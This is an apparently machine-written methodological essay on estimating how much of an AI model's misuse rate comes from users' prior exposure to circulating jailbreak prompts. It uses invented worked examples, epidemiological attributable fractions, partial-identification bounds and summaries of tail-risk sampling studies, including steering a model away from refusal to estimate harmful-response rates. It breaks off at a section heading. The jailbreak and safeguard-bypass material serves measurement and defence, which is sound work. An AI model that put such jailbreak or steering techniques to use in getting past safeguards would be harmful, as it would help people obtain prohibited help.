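# Estimating a deployed AI model's intrinsic misuse rate when users' prior exposure to harmful prompts is unobserved

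## The problem of hidden prior exposure

Companies that offer AI models to the public prohibit some uses, such as writing malware, but some users get that help anyway. The model's misuse rate is the share of accounts that do so in a given period. A company can estimate this rate from its own records, but it usually cannot tell from them which users had seen prompts for getting around an AI model's safeguards, for instance on a forum, before using its model. The measured rate therefore combines misuse that would have happened anyway with misuse that earlier exposure made possible. "Intrinsic misuse rate" is a loose name for the rate that would remain without that exposure.

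Suppose that in one month a company has 1,000,000 active accounts, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) obtain prohibited help from its model. The company wants to know how much of this misuse would remain if none of its users had seen jailbreak prompts before. If nearly all of it would remain, there is little point in tracking the prompts that circulate elsewhere, but if hardly any would, tracking them may be the best thing the company can do.

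We assume for now that the company finds every case of misuse and never flags a harmless account. Real detectors make both kinds of error, and Goldstein and Sastry (2024) warn in *The PPOu Framework* that undetected malicious use may differ systematically from detected malicious use.

### Misuse, jailbreaks and the unit of a rate

Misuse here means obtaining help that the company's policy prohibits, so a refused request does not count. In some fields, a policy cannot cleanly separate misuse from legitimate use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into prohibited use, two grades of "dual use", and benign use. Writing code that exploits a software flaw falls into the high-risk dual-use class. Professional security testers do this routinely, but Anthropic still expects to block it until it has better ways of limiting access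 to people it knows to be legitimate. Two companies with different policies could therefore report different misuse rates for the same conduct.

The same company describes a jailbreak as an unusual way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaking and misuse only partly overlap. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. About a quarter said they had tried to get an answer the chatbot had at first refused. Fun, curiosity about the limits and wanting specific information were about equally common motives. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. Most of these attempts may not have been misuse, and the survey counted them whether or not they succeeded. Misuse also doesn't require a jailbreak, because a user can get prohibited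 help with a plain request if the model fails to refuse it.

A user has prior exposure if they had seen jailbreak or other harmful prompts before the period in which the company counts misuse. Reading one in a forum thread is enough, even if the user never tried it.

A rate also needs a unit and a period. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two automatic detectors over 777,453 English conversations that people held with 25 models in 2023, on public sites for trying out and comparing chatbots. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of the users' messages but 6.82% of the conversations, since a single flagged message is enough to flag a conversation. (The detectors looked for hostility and for toxic or sexual content, which is not the same as misuse, but the arithmetic works the same way for any kind of flag.)

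When the unit is the account, the misuse rate also depends on the length of the period. If, hypothetically, 1 in 1,000 of a stable set of accounts misuses a model each month, the yearly rate could be 1 in 1,000 if the same accounts do so every month, or 12 in 1,000 if different accounts do. A share of conversations does not accumulate this way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) specifies both the unit and the period for its GPT-5.4 sample, which consists of about 700,000 conversations whose last user message fell between 12 and 26 March 2026. From here on, the unit is the account and the period is one month.

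### Why the company cannot see exposure

Most exposure to harmful prompts happens outside the company's own service. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared over about a year on Reddit, in invitation-only Discord chat groups, on prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. A company can collect such prompts too, but it has no way of knowing which of its account holders have read them.

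Users also carry over experience from other companies' models. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 that about half use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives usage shares for seven products, from 44% for ChatGPT and 24% for Gemini down to 3% for Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, and since only about half of adults use any chatbot, each user averages more than two products. The maker of one product has no record of the prompts its users tried on the others.

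The company's own records also have gaps. If it deletes conversations after some months, a user who first tried a jailbreak a year ago looks the same as one who never did. If a banned user returns under another email address, the new account's history doesn't include their earlier activity. Someone other than the account's owner may also be using the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers selected notable cases rather than typical ones, describes an attacker who worked for roughly three weeks through a stolen API key, the code that lets a customer's software call an AI model.

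Some exposure leaves a trace. In the conversations that Zeng and colleagues examined, 6,403 messages set off the jailbreak detector, but these contained only 2,199 distinct texts. Some of the repeats may come from one person trying again. Still, a user who pastes in an exact copy of a text that circulates elsewhere has evidently seen it before. The absence of copied text doesn't show that a user had no exposure, because someone who has read dozens of such texts may write a new one or never use any.

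AI companies lack a record of which texts have reached which people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) had such a record in *What Victims Take Away*, a study of Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player guards a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tries to get the models guarding other accounts to grant access. Every player could read the full text of each attack on their own account. When an attack beat a player, that player used it on someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases. The rate was 0.03% for comparable texts that were circulating at the same time but had never reached the player.

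This is good evidence that people reuse attacks they have encountered, at least when they have seen them work. But an AI company could not apply the percentages to its own users, because the game permitted and rewarded attacks, and the percentages measure only the reuse of one particular text. A player who had never received that text could still attack with a different one, so the two figures do not compare how often exposed and unexposed people attack by any means.

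### One equation with three unknowns

Let p be the misuse rate, which is 0.1% in the invented case. Let π be the exposed share, the share of accounts whose users have prior exposure. Let r0 be the misuse rate among users without prior exposure and r1 the rate among exposed users. The rate ratio ρ is r1 divided by r0, so a ρ of 3 means that exposed users misuse the model three times as often as unexposed users.

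With N accounts, πN belong to exposed users and (1 − π)N to the rest. The exposed users account for r1 × πN cases of misuse and the others for r0 × (1 − π)N. Together these make up all the cases, pN. Dividing by N gives

p = (1 − π)r0 + πr1

This is bookkeeping and assumes nothing about how people behave. The company knows the left-hand side. On the right it knows none of π, r0 and r1 (ρ is no fourth unknown, since r0 and r1 determine it), and very different values add up to the same total. Here are two invented possibilities for the company with 1,000,000 accounts:

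| | Possibility A | Possibility B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share, π | 20% | 20% |
| Rate among the unexposed, r0 | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Rate among the exposed, r1 | 0.18% | 0.42% |
| Rate ratio, ρ | 2.25 | 21 |
| Misusing accounts, unexposed users | 640 | 160 |
| Misusing accounts, exposed users | 360 | 840 |
| Misuse rate, p | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The company counts 1,000 misusing accounts in both A and B, but the misuse rate among unexposed accounts is four times as high in A. The exposed share is 20% in both, so the company could not tell A from B even if it knew exactly how many accounts had been exposed.

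Knowing only the rate ratio does not settle the matter either. Putting ρr0 in place of r1 and solving for r0 gives

r0 = p / (1 + π(ρ − 1))

If exposed users' misuse rate is 21 times that of unexposed users (ρ = 21), the intrinsic rate r0 is 0.02% when 20% of accounts have exposed users (π = 20%), and 0.08% when only 1.25% do. The company therefore needs both π and ρ to estimate r0.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not help either. If the company treats its 1,000 cases as a sample, chance leaves p uncertain by about 6% of its value in either direction. Ten times as many accounts would cut that to about 2%, but the fourfold gap between A and B would not change. Statisticians say that such data do not identify r0, meaning that even an unlimited number of accounts recorded in this way would not determine its value.

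### Confounding, bounds and sensitivity analysis

Even if the company learned both π and ρ and calculated r0, it might still not have the answer to its question, because of confounding. A confounder is a factor that affects both which group a person falls into and the outcome. Intent is the obvious candidate here. Somebody who wants to write malware is more likely to look for jailbreak prompts, and also more likely to misuse a model without them. In Tensor Trust, Chen and colleagues found that reuse came mainly from players who were already attacking others, and that newcomers contributed little.

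If exposed users were more inclined to misuse the model even before exposure, some of the gap between r0 and r1 would persist in a world without jailbreak prompts. In that case r0, the rate among users who happen to be unexposed, is lower than the rate all users would have had if nobody had been exposed, and either could be called the "intrinsic" rate. Intent is an unmeasured confounder because no company records it directly.

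Data that cannot identify a quantity may still place bounds on it, which are the lowest and highest values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. If the company knows only that π is 20%, all 1,000 misusing accounts could belong to exposed users, which would make r0 zero. They could also all be among the other 800,000 accounts, which would make r0 0.125%. Further assumptions can narrow this range, but if one is false, the narrower range may exclude the true value.

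A sensitivity analysis recomputes the result over a range of values for quantities the data do not reveal. With p at 0.1% and π at 20%, r0 is 0.1% if ρ is 1, 0.05% if ρ is 6 and 0.02% if ρ is 21. The analysis cannot identify the true ρ, but readers who find a ratio of 21 absurd can discard that end of the range, and those who find it plausible can see the r0 it implies.

### The level of a rate and the comparison of two models

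A company may want to know whether people misuse one model more than another, such as a new version more than the old one. It can sometimes answer this without knowing either model's r0, the misuse rate among unexposed users. By the formula above, each model's r0 is its p divided by 1 + π(ρ − 1). If the two models' users have the same exposed share π and the same rate ratio ρ, the divisor is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio of their rates. A model with twice the misuse rate p then also has twice the rate among unexposed users.

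Two models can have different misuse rates solely because their users differ. Suppose one hypothetical model has a misuse rate of 0.1%, another has a rate of 0.2%, and ρ is 21 for both. If 20% of the first model's users and 45% of the second's have prior exposure, r0 is 0.02% for each model, and the apparent difference comes entirely from who uses them. The company needs outside information about the sizes of π and ρ to estimate r0 for one model, but to compare two models it needs to know how much π and ρ differ between their users, which may be easier to find out.

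Zeng and colleagues found a similar difference, though they measured harassing content in users' messages rather than misuse. The share of conversations with such content ranged from 0.54% to 7.21% across 24 models. To test whether the models provoked it, the researchers separately examined each user's first message, sent before the model had replied. Rates ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% in first messages, but only from 0.34% to 2.26% in messages that followed a reply. The researchers concluded that most of the spread reflects which users each model attracts. However, people may also write differently to a model they have deliberately chosen, and the data cannot separate that from a difference in audience. Zeng and colleagues also advise against treating the absolute rates as typical of deployed models, because their conversations come from sites where people go to test chatbots.

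## What "intrinsic misuse rate" can mean

"Intrinsic misuse rate" could refer to at least four quantities, much as "biological effect" has had more than one meaning in vaccine research. A company choosing between two models and a company wondering whether jailbreak forums matter may both ask for an intrinsic rate, but they need different numbers.

| Quantity | What it measures | Decision it serves |
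|---|---|---|
| Rate among the unexposed, r0 | Misuse by those users who happen to have no prior exposure | How closely to watch accounts that show no sign of exposure |
| Counterfactual rate, θ | Misuse by all users if nobody had prior exposure | How much to spend on reducing exposure |
| Standardised rate | Misuse if the model had a fixed reference mix of users | Which of two models or versions to prefer |
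| Model's own rate | Share of harmful responses to a fixed set of requests | Whether the safeguards are good enough for release |

Both r0 and θ describe misuse without exposure, so they are easy to confuse. They are equal if unexposed users are typical of all users in how they would behave without exposure, but confounding by intent can make them very different.

### When people who intend misuse seek out jailbreaks

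Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of a company's 1,000,000 users intend misuse. Of these, 60% have prior exposure to harmful prompts, compared with 4% of other users. Users who intend misuse succeed 20% of the time if they have been exposed and 5% of the time if they haven't. Users who don't intend misuse never misuse the model.

| Group | Accounts | Misusing accounts | Misusing accounts if nobody had exposure |
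|---|---|---|---|
| Intend misuse, exposed | 6,000 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Intend misuse, unexposed | 4,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Other users, exposed | 39,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Other users, unexposed | 950,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,400 | 500 |

The misuse rate p is 1,400 in a million, or 0.14%. The last column assumes that without exposure, 5% of the 6,000 exposed users who intend misuse would have succeeded, the same share as among the 4,000 unexposed users who intend it. That gives a counterfactual rate θ of 0.05%. The rate among unexposed users, r0, is 200 out of 954,400, or 0.021%. This is less than half of θ because only 0.4% of unexposed users intend misuse, compared with 1% of all users.

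Comparing exposed with unexposed users is even more misleading. The rate among exposed users, r1, is 1,200 out of 45,600, or 2.6%, so the crude ratio r1/r0 is about 126. Yet exposure only quadruples the risk that a person who intends misuse will succeed. The remaining factor of about 31 would be present even if exposure had no effect, because people who intend misuse make up 13% of the exposed group and 0.4% of the unexposed group.

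A company that mistook r0 for θ would conclude that exposure accounts for 85% of its misuse, when the true share is 64% (900 of the 1,400 cases). Epidemiologists call this share the population attributable fraction, (p − θ)/p.

The company could also make an error in the opposite direction. Suppose it somehow learns that exposure quadruples the risk and that 4.56% of its accounts have exposed users. If it puts both numbers into the formula p / (1 + π(ρ − 1)), with ρ = 4, the result is 0.123%, which would mean that exposure accounts for only 12% of misuse. The formula gives r0 when ρ is the crude ratio, 126. With the causal ratio of 4, it gives neither r0 nor θ, because the calculation then assumes that exposed users had average risk before exposure.

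The same mistake is common in epidemiology, where the calculation is called Levin's formula. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) works through a hypothetical case in which high blood pressure raises the risk of a disease by half. The disease rate is about 0.11 among people without high blood pressure, but it would be 0.12 if nobody had high blood pressure, because the people who have it also tend to be less physically active. Levin's formula attributes 18.4% of the disease to high blood pressure, but the correct figure is 20%. The error is small because activity differs only moderately between the two groups, whereas intent differs greatly in the misuse example.

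Miettinen's alternative avoids the error by starting from the cases. It multiplies the share of cases that were exposed by (R − 1)/R, where R is the causal ratio. In the misuse example, 1,200 of the 1,400 misusing accounts (86%) belong to exposed users, and 86% times 3/4 gives the right answer, 64%. Ferguson and colleagues point out that if the effect varies between groups, R must be the ratio for the people who were actually exposed. This version suits an AI company better because it requires exposure histories for 1,400 accounts rather than a million. The company would still have to find R, and the crude ratio in its data is not a reliable estimate of it.

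For real models, r0 may not be below θ. Many people try jailbreaks out of curiosity or for fun, as Grosse and Ebert's respondents reported. If such people were more likely to have seen jailbreak prompts than people who intend misuse, r0 would be higher than θ. Chen and colleagues found that players who already attacked others did most of the reuse in Tensor Trust, which suggests the opposite, but attacking was the aim of that game.

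### What a world without exposure would be like

The counterfactual rate is also ambiguous, because users could lack prior exposure for more than one reason. If jailbreak prompts had never circulated, the company would not have trained its model to resist them, and the model might be easier to misuse with a homemade prompt. If the prompts instead disappeared now, the model would keep its defences. We define θ for the current model, with its present safeguards and the same users.

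Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, makes the related argument that the effect of removing a health condition from a population is undefined until one specifies how it is removed. Preventing a heavy smoker's lung cancer by keeping him from ever smoking would also remove much of his risk of heart disease, but curing the cancer with chemotherapy would not. Greenland also warns against assuming that people who escape a condition through treatment will fare like people who never had it. Using r0 for θ makes the same error, because it assumes that exposed users would behave like unexposed users if their exposure were removed.

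Standard methods for estimating such fractions also assume "no interference", meaning that one person's exposure does not affect another person's outcome. *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* (Talbot, Mésidor and colleagues, 2026) lists this condition among the requirements of its estimator. The assumption is doubtful for jailbreaks because an exposed user may pass on the model's answers to a friend who would otherwise have asked the model for them, or may use a jailbreak so often that the company notices and blocks it for everyone.

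### A standardised rate for a reference population

To standardise a rate, the company divides users into groups, finds the misuse rate in each group and averages these rates using fixed weights. If m1, m2 and so on are the model's misuse rates in the groups, and w1, w2 and so on are the groups' shares of a reference population, then

standardised rate = w1m1 + w2m2 + ...

Two models that have the same rate in every group get the same standardised rate, even if one has many more users who intend misuse. However, the standardised rate depends on the reference population. If only 0.5% of the reference users intended misuse, and everything else stayed as in the example above, the same model's standardised rate would be 0.07% instead of 0.14%. The standardised rate is therefore useful for comparisons, but it does not estimate how much misuse to expect.

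The counterfactual rate is a special case in which the reference population is the company's own users with all exposure removed. To calculate it this way, the company would have to group users by intent and exposure, but it records neither. It could instead group them by country or by how long they have used chatbots. Grouping by experience may be worth doing, because Grosse and Ebert found that very recent and very long-term users reported jailbreak attempts more often than other users. However, it would remove only the part of the difference in intent and exposure that is associated with experience.

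Different companies would also need to agree on the reference population. The closest to a shared one may be WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers took 100,000 of these conversations, kept each one up to the user's last message and had a newer model write the final reply. They did this for three GPT-5 models and used automatic graders to count several kinds of bad behaviour. The results correctly predicted which of two models would do better in real use 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used OpenAI's own recent conversations.

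Using the same conversations for every model removes differences between the models' audiences, including differences in exposure. But exposure stays at the WildChat users' level, which is unknown, and any jailbreaks in the collection date from 2023 and 2024. The graders also counted bad replies rather than the share of accounts that obtained prohibited help, and some bad replies, such as deceiving the user about a web search, have nothing to do with misuse.

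### The model's own rate of harmful responses

A laboratory can test a model without any users by choosing a set of harmful requests and counting how often the model complies. The main difficulty is that the model's responses to the same request vary. It may refuse 9,999 times and comply the next time, so a test that collects one response per request will miss most rare failures.

In February 2025, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to predict such failures from a small test. They measured the probability that each request would draw out a particular harmful output, which they called its elicitation probability. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a large deployment will include worse requests than any in the test. The researchers therefore extrapolated from the top of the range:

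1. Convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), which rises with q.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line through these points. (The statistical theory of extreme values gives a reason to expect a line at the top of the range.)
4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as 1 in 90,000, and read off the score of the worst request among 90,000.

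To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had tuned only for helpfulness write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for the worst request fell within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. They also report that 86% of the misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk. This accuracy is useful when the quantity ranges over many orders of magnitude, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for most decisions. In most of the experiments, the harmful output was defined as one fixed sentence or a keyword in it, so other wordings of the same instructions did not count.

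In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives a response that an automatic judge considers harmful. They use importance sampling, drawing responses from a version of the model that misbehaves more often and then correcting for the difference. They make this unsafe version by shifting the model's internal activations away from refusal. Each harmful response x counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, where P(x) is its probability under the original model and Q(x) is its probability under the unsafe one.

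Suppose that only one response to a request is harmful, and that the original model gives it with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe model with probability 0.2. In 500 draws from the unsafe model, it will appear about 100 times. Each appearance is weighted by 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the estimate for the original model is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. The same number of draws from the original model would most likely produce no harmful response.

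The paper tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them in 10,000 tries per request. Importance sampling matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a company has for its own models but outside researchers usually don't.

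Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to make the request more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A model's "own" rate therefore depends heavily on which wordings the laboratory puts in its fixed set.

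Neither method yields a misuse rate among users. To see what is missing, suppose a user sends k requests in a month and the model complies with them independently, with probabilities q1 to qk. If one harmful response is enough for misuse, the probability that this user misuses the model is

1 − (1 − q1)(1 − q2)...(1 − qk)

The misuse rate p is the average, over all accounts, of the chance that an account gets harmful help at least once. A laboratory can estimate q, the chance that the model helps, for any request it thinks of, but it does not know who sends which requests or how often. In an invented example, a user who sends a plain request 100 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting help each time, has a 1% chance of getting help at least once. A user who has read about a jailbreak that works 5% of the time and tries it five times has a 23% chance. The model is the same in both cases,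 and exposure has changed only what the user sends.

One argument for calling the model's own rate intrinsic is that users' exposure can't change it once the requests are fixed. But the laboratory has to decide whether to include jailbreak prompts among those requests, and that choice affects the measured rate as exposure does among real users.

The researchers acknowledge this gap. Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution, and consider only adversaries who do not adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues leave a model of ordinary users' prompts to future work. A newer paper, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, without needing access to their weights. Its method uses artificial prompts built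 from another model's vocabulary, and the probabilities varied substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are reference measures, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

### Whether only the total rate matters

One could object that a company has no use for the misuse rate without exposure, because jailbreak prompts do circulate. Malware harms its victim just as much if its author needed help from a forum to make it. On this view, exposure is part of the environment in which people use the model, and p is the only rate worth knowing.

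A company should use p to decide how many reviewers to hire or whether the harm from its model is tolerable at present. It can also estimate p without knowing any user's history.

But a company cannot learn from p alone what would reduce misuse. A second company could have the same misuse rate as the one in the example above, 0.14%, but have users who intend misuse succeed 14% of the time whether or not they have seen a jailbreak. If all prior exposure disappeared, the first company would have 900 fewer misusing accounts and the second would have as many as before. The second company should put its effort into the model's responses to plain requests, or into identifying people who intend misuse. Even the crude ratio might mislead the second company, because it is 31 there although exposure has no effect.

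Public health uses the same split. Talbot and colleagues describe attributable fractions as a guide to policies and interventions. The total is still used as one side of the comparison. For example, *The effects of hypothetical behavioral interventions on the 13-year incidence of overweight/obesity* compares children's risk under specified changes in behaviour with their risk if they behave as they normally would.

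If exposure never lowers misuse, the difference between p and θ is the most that limiting exposure could reduce misuse, not a forecast of what a real measure would achieve. *Pathway-specific population attributable fractions* notes that even successful health interventions usually remove only part of a risk factor and cannot undo past exposure. A company that gets jailbreak prompts taken down from a website has the same problem, because people who have read them will remember them. If it halved exposure among users who intend misuse, from 60% to 30%, misuse in the example would fall from 1,400 accounts to 950. Removing all exposure would bring it down to 500.

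Greenland concludes that measures meant for policy should describe the effects of feasible actions, such as an anti-smoking campaign, rather than the effect of eliminating smoking. *Are social causes so different from all other causes?*, a reply to his paper, agrees that studies of causes give poor estimates of an intervention's effects, but argues that they provide crucial clues for designing one.

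The objection still has some force. A company that can block circulating jailbreaks for a random half of its accounts can compare the two halves' total misuse rates without estimating θ. But this compares totals under two policies, so a single p would not be enough. Before building such a system, the company would also want to know whether it could be worthwhile. A lower bound on θ close to p would show that reducing exposure can't achieve much, even if the exact value of θ were unknown.

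## Bounds on the rate without exposure

A company that knows roughly how many of its users have prior exposure can bound the misuse rate without exposure, even if it can't tell which users they are. The method comes from economics. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, studied data in which at most a share λ of the records are wrong, but the researcher doesn't know which ones. They worked out the lowest and highest values a percentage in the population of interest could have.

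For misuse, the records are accounts. The "wrong" ones belong to exposed users, because they record what people do after exposure rather than what they would have done without it. λ is then an upper limit on the exposed share π. Suppose the invented company, with 1,000,000 accounts and a misuse rate p of 0.1%, knows that at most 5% of its accounts belong to exposed users.

### What the exposed share alone implies

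Solving the bookkeeping equation p = (1 − π)r0 + πr1 for the rate among the unexposed gives

r0 = (p − πr1) / (1 − π)

The company knows p, but r1 could be anything from 0 to 100%. If no exposed user misuses the model, all the cases belong to unexposed users and r0 is p/(1 − π). If every exposed user misuses it, r0 is (p − π)/(1 − π). A larger π raises the first of these values and lowers the second, so both extremes occur when π is as large as it can be, at λ:

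(p − λ)/(1 − λ) ≤ r0 ≤ p/(1 − λ)

A rate must lie between 0 and 1, so a bound below 0 is set to 0 and a bound above 1 is set to 1. When p is 0.1% and λ is 5%, the lower formula gives −5.2%, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is 0.105%, or 1,000 cases among 950,000 accounts.

The counterfactual rate θ also depends on how exposed users would have behaved without exposure. Let c be the misuse rate they would have had. Then θ = (1 − π)r0 + πc. Since (1 − π)r0 equals p − πr1, this becomes

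θ = p + π(c − r1)

The difference c − r1 lies between −1 and 1, so

p − λ ≤ θ ≤ p + λ

again with cut-offs at 0 and 1. For the invented company, θ lies between 0 and 5.1%. The upper limit describes a very strange situation, in which none of the 50,000 exposed users misuses the model but all of them would have done so if they had never seen a jailbreak prompt. Still, nothing in the company's records contradicts it.

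These two pairs of limits correspond to two models in Horowitz and Manski's paper. In their "contaminated" model, whether a record is wrong is unrelated to its true value, so the correct records are typical of the whole population and the researcher only needs the percentage among them. In their "corrupted" model, errors may be concentrated among unusual people, so the researcher has to allow for the possibility that the wrong records have any true values.

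The contaminated bounds apply to r0 because r0 is defined as the rate among the "correct" records, those of unexposed users. They hold even if people who intend misuse seek out jailbreaks. The corrupted bounds apply to θ because θ is the rate across all users, with exposed users counted as they would have behaved without exposure. If exposure were independent of how people would behave without it, r0 and θ would be equal, and the narrower contaminated bounds would apply to both.

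Horowitz and Manski's example shows that such bounds can be informative. The US Census Bureau's figures on household income include estimates for households that refuse an interview or leave out part of their income. Horowitz and Manski calculated that at most 12.1% of households in the 1989 figures had some or all of their income estimated. According to those figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. The share must then be between 44.8% and 58.6% among households that reported fully, and would have been between 39.4% and 63.6% if every household had done so.

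Bounds on misuse are much less informative because misuse is rare. In the income data, λ is about a quarter of the observed percentage, but for the invented company, λ is 50 times the misuse rate. The table shows the bounds for other values of λ, with p still at 0.1%.

| Upper limit on the exposed share, λ | Bounds on r0 | Bounds on θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% to 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 0 to 0.1% | 0 to 0.2% |
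| 5% | 0 to 0.105% | 0 to 5.1% |
| 20% | 0 to 0.125% | 0 to 20.1% |

When exposure is at least as common as misuse (λ ≥ p), both lower limits are zero, so the exposed share alone cannot rule out an intrinsic rate of zero, whether "intrinsic" means r0 or θ. If the company has 1,000 misusing accounts and at least 1,000 exposed users, every one of those accounts could belong to an exposed user. To establish that r0 is at least half of p, the company would have to know that no more than about 1 account in 2,000 has an exposed user. Exposure that rare seems very unlikely when people share jailbreak prompts on sites as popular as Reddit.

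The exposed share alone cannot show that exposure matters, either. As Horowitz and Manski point out, the observed percentage always lies within the bounds, so the data never rule out that the errors made no difference. They also prove that the bounds are tight, meaning that every value inside them is consistent with the data. The company can therefore narrow the bounds only by learning or assuming something more.

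### Assuming that exposure never lowers misuse

θ can reach its upper limit of 5.1% only if exposure prevents a great deal of misuse. Monotonicity, the assumption that prior exposure never lowers misuse, rules this out. It implies that c is at most r1, so θ = p + π(c − r1) is at most p, which lowers the upper limit on θ from 5.1% to 0.1%.

The upper limit on r0 can also fall from 0.105% to p, which is 0.1%, if the company assumes both monotonicity and that exposed users would have misused the model at least as often as unexposed users even without exposure. Together, these assumptions imply that the rate ratio ρ is at least 1. Monotonicity alone is not enough. Suppose that everyone who reads jailbreak prompts is a hobbyist who would never misuse a model. Exposure then lowers nobody's misuse, but all 1,000 cases come from the 950,000 unexposed accounts, so r0 is 0.105%.

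Pepper, in *How Do Response Problems Affect Survey Measurement of Trends in Drug Use?*, makes a similar assumption about people who do not answer surveys. In 1997, 42.4% of the twelfth-graders who took part in Monitoring the Future, a US school survey, said they had used an illegal drug in the past year. About 15% of the students selected did not take part. Pepper assumes that drug use was at least as common among them as among the others, which puts the rate for all the students between 42% and 51%. (This leaves out the schools that declined to participate, between 30% and 50% of those selected each year.)

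Some evidence supports Pepper's assumption. In the Washington area, a follow-up to a different national drug survey offered nonrespondents money and a shorter questionnaire. Nearly 40% of them answered, and they reported more drug use than the original respondents. The remaining nonrespondents may have differed from those who answered. For an AI company, the equivalent evidence would show how inclined exposed users were to misuse models before their exposure, which is harder to obtain.

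Monotonicity could fail in several ways. A user may read in a forum that a company bans accounts for trying a certain prompt, and decide not to try it. Someone may try a borrowed jailbreak on another company's model, get a refusal and give up. The company's filters may recognise and block a widely shared prompt when a plain request from the same user would have succeeded. An exposed user may have got the help they wanted from another model before the month began. How often these things happen is an open question.

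The upper limit on θ still holds if exposure prevents some misuse, provided it causes at least as many cases as it prevents. Without exposure, the number of misusing accounts would be the observed number, minus the cases that exposure caused, plus the cases it prevented. Even if exposure prevents more cases than it causes, the error may be small. With 50,000 exposed users, a net preventive effect on 1 in 1,000 of them would add 50 accounts and raise θ to 0.105%. The effect would have to reach 1 in 50 to make θ twice the observed rate.

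Pepper treats false answers in the same way. He notes that some respondents may falsely claim to use drugs because they want to fit into a deviant culture, but assumes that false denials are at least as common. This seems reasonable for a group of arrestees whose answers researchers compared with urine tests in 1988. Of these, 27.9% falsely denied recent cocaine use and 1.4% falsely claimed it. For marijuana, the rates were closer, at 18.1% and 6.4%. An AI company has no equivalent of the urine test, because its records do not show what a user would have done without exposure.

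### Limiting the rate ratio

Monotonicity lowers the upper limits but leaves the lower limits at zero. To raise the lower limit on r0, the company can assume that exposed users misuse the model at most R times as often as unexposed users. If the rate ratio ρ lies between 1 and R, the formula from the first section,

r0 = p / (1 + π(ρ − 1)),

gives the lowest r0 when both π and ρ are as high as possible. The bounds are therefore

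p / (1 + λ(R − 1)) ≤ r0 ≤ p

The lower limit is above zero for any finite R, but it can be very low. The table gives r0 and r1 for four combinations, with p at 0.1%. The last column shows how far r0 falls below p, as a percentage of p.

| Exposed share, π | Rate ratio, ρ | Rate among the unexposed, r0 | Rate among the exposed, r1 | (p − r0)/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.069% | 0.69% | 31% |
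| 5% | 100 | 0.017% | 1.7% | 83% |
| 20% | 10 | 0.036% | 0.36% | 64% |
| 20% | 100 | 0.005% | 0.48% | 95% |

If at most 5% of users have prior exposure and the ratio is at most 10, r0 lies between 0.069% and 0.1%, which is precise enough for many decisions. If the limits are 20% and 100, the range widens to between 0.005% and 0.1%.

A ratio of 100 is compatible with low rates of misuse, even among exposed users. With 5% of users exposed, it means that 1.7% of exposed users misuse the model in a month. Even if every case came from exposed users, which would make the ratio infinite, only 2% of them would be misusing it. When misuse is this rare, a company should look at the rates themselves before ruling out a large ratio.

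r0 is half the observed rate when π(ρ − 1) = 1. This requires ρ = 21 if 5% of users are exposed and ρ = 6 if 20% are.

These two combinations could describe the same users under different definitions of exposure. Suppose 5% of users have studied jailbreak prompts closely and misuse the model 21 times as often as people who have never seen one. Another 15% have seen a prompt in passing and misuse the model no more than if they hadn't. If a company counts only the first group as exposed, π is 5% and ρ is 21. If it counts both groups, π is 20% and ρ is 6, the average when a quarter of exposed users have a ratio of 21 and the rest have a ratio of 1. Both definitions give an r0 of 0.05%.

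The company would underestimate r0 if it took π from a survey with the broad definition and ρ from a study with the narrow one. An exposed share of 20% and a ratio of 21 would give an r0 of 0.02%, less than half the correct figure.

### Levin's fraction and the lower limit on θ

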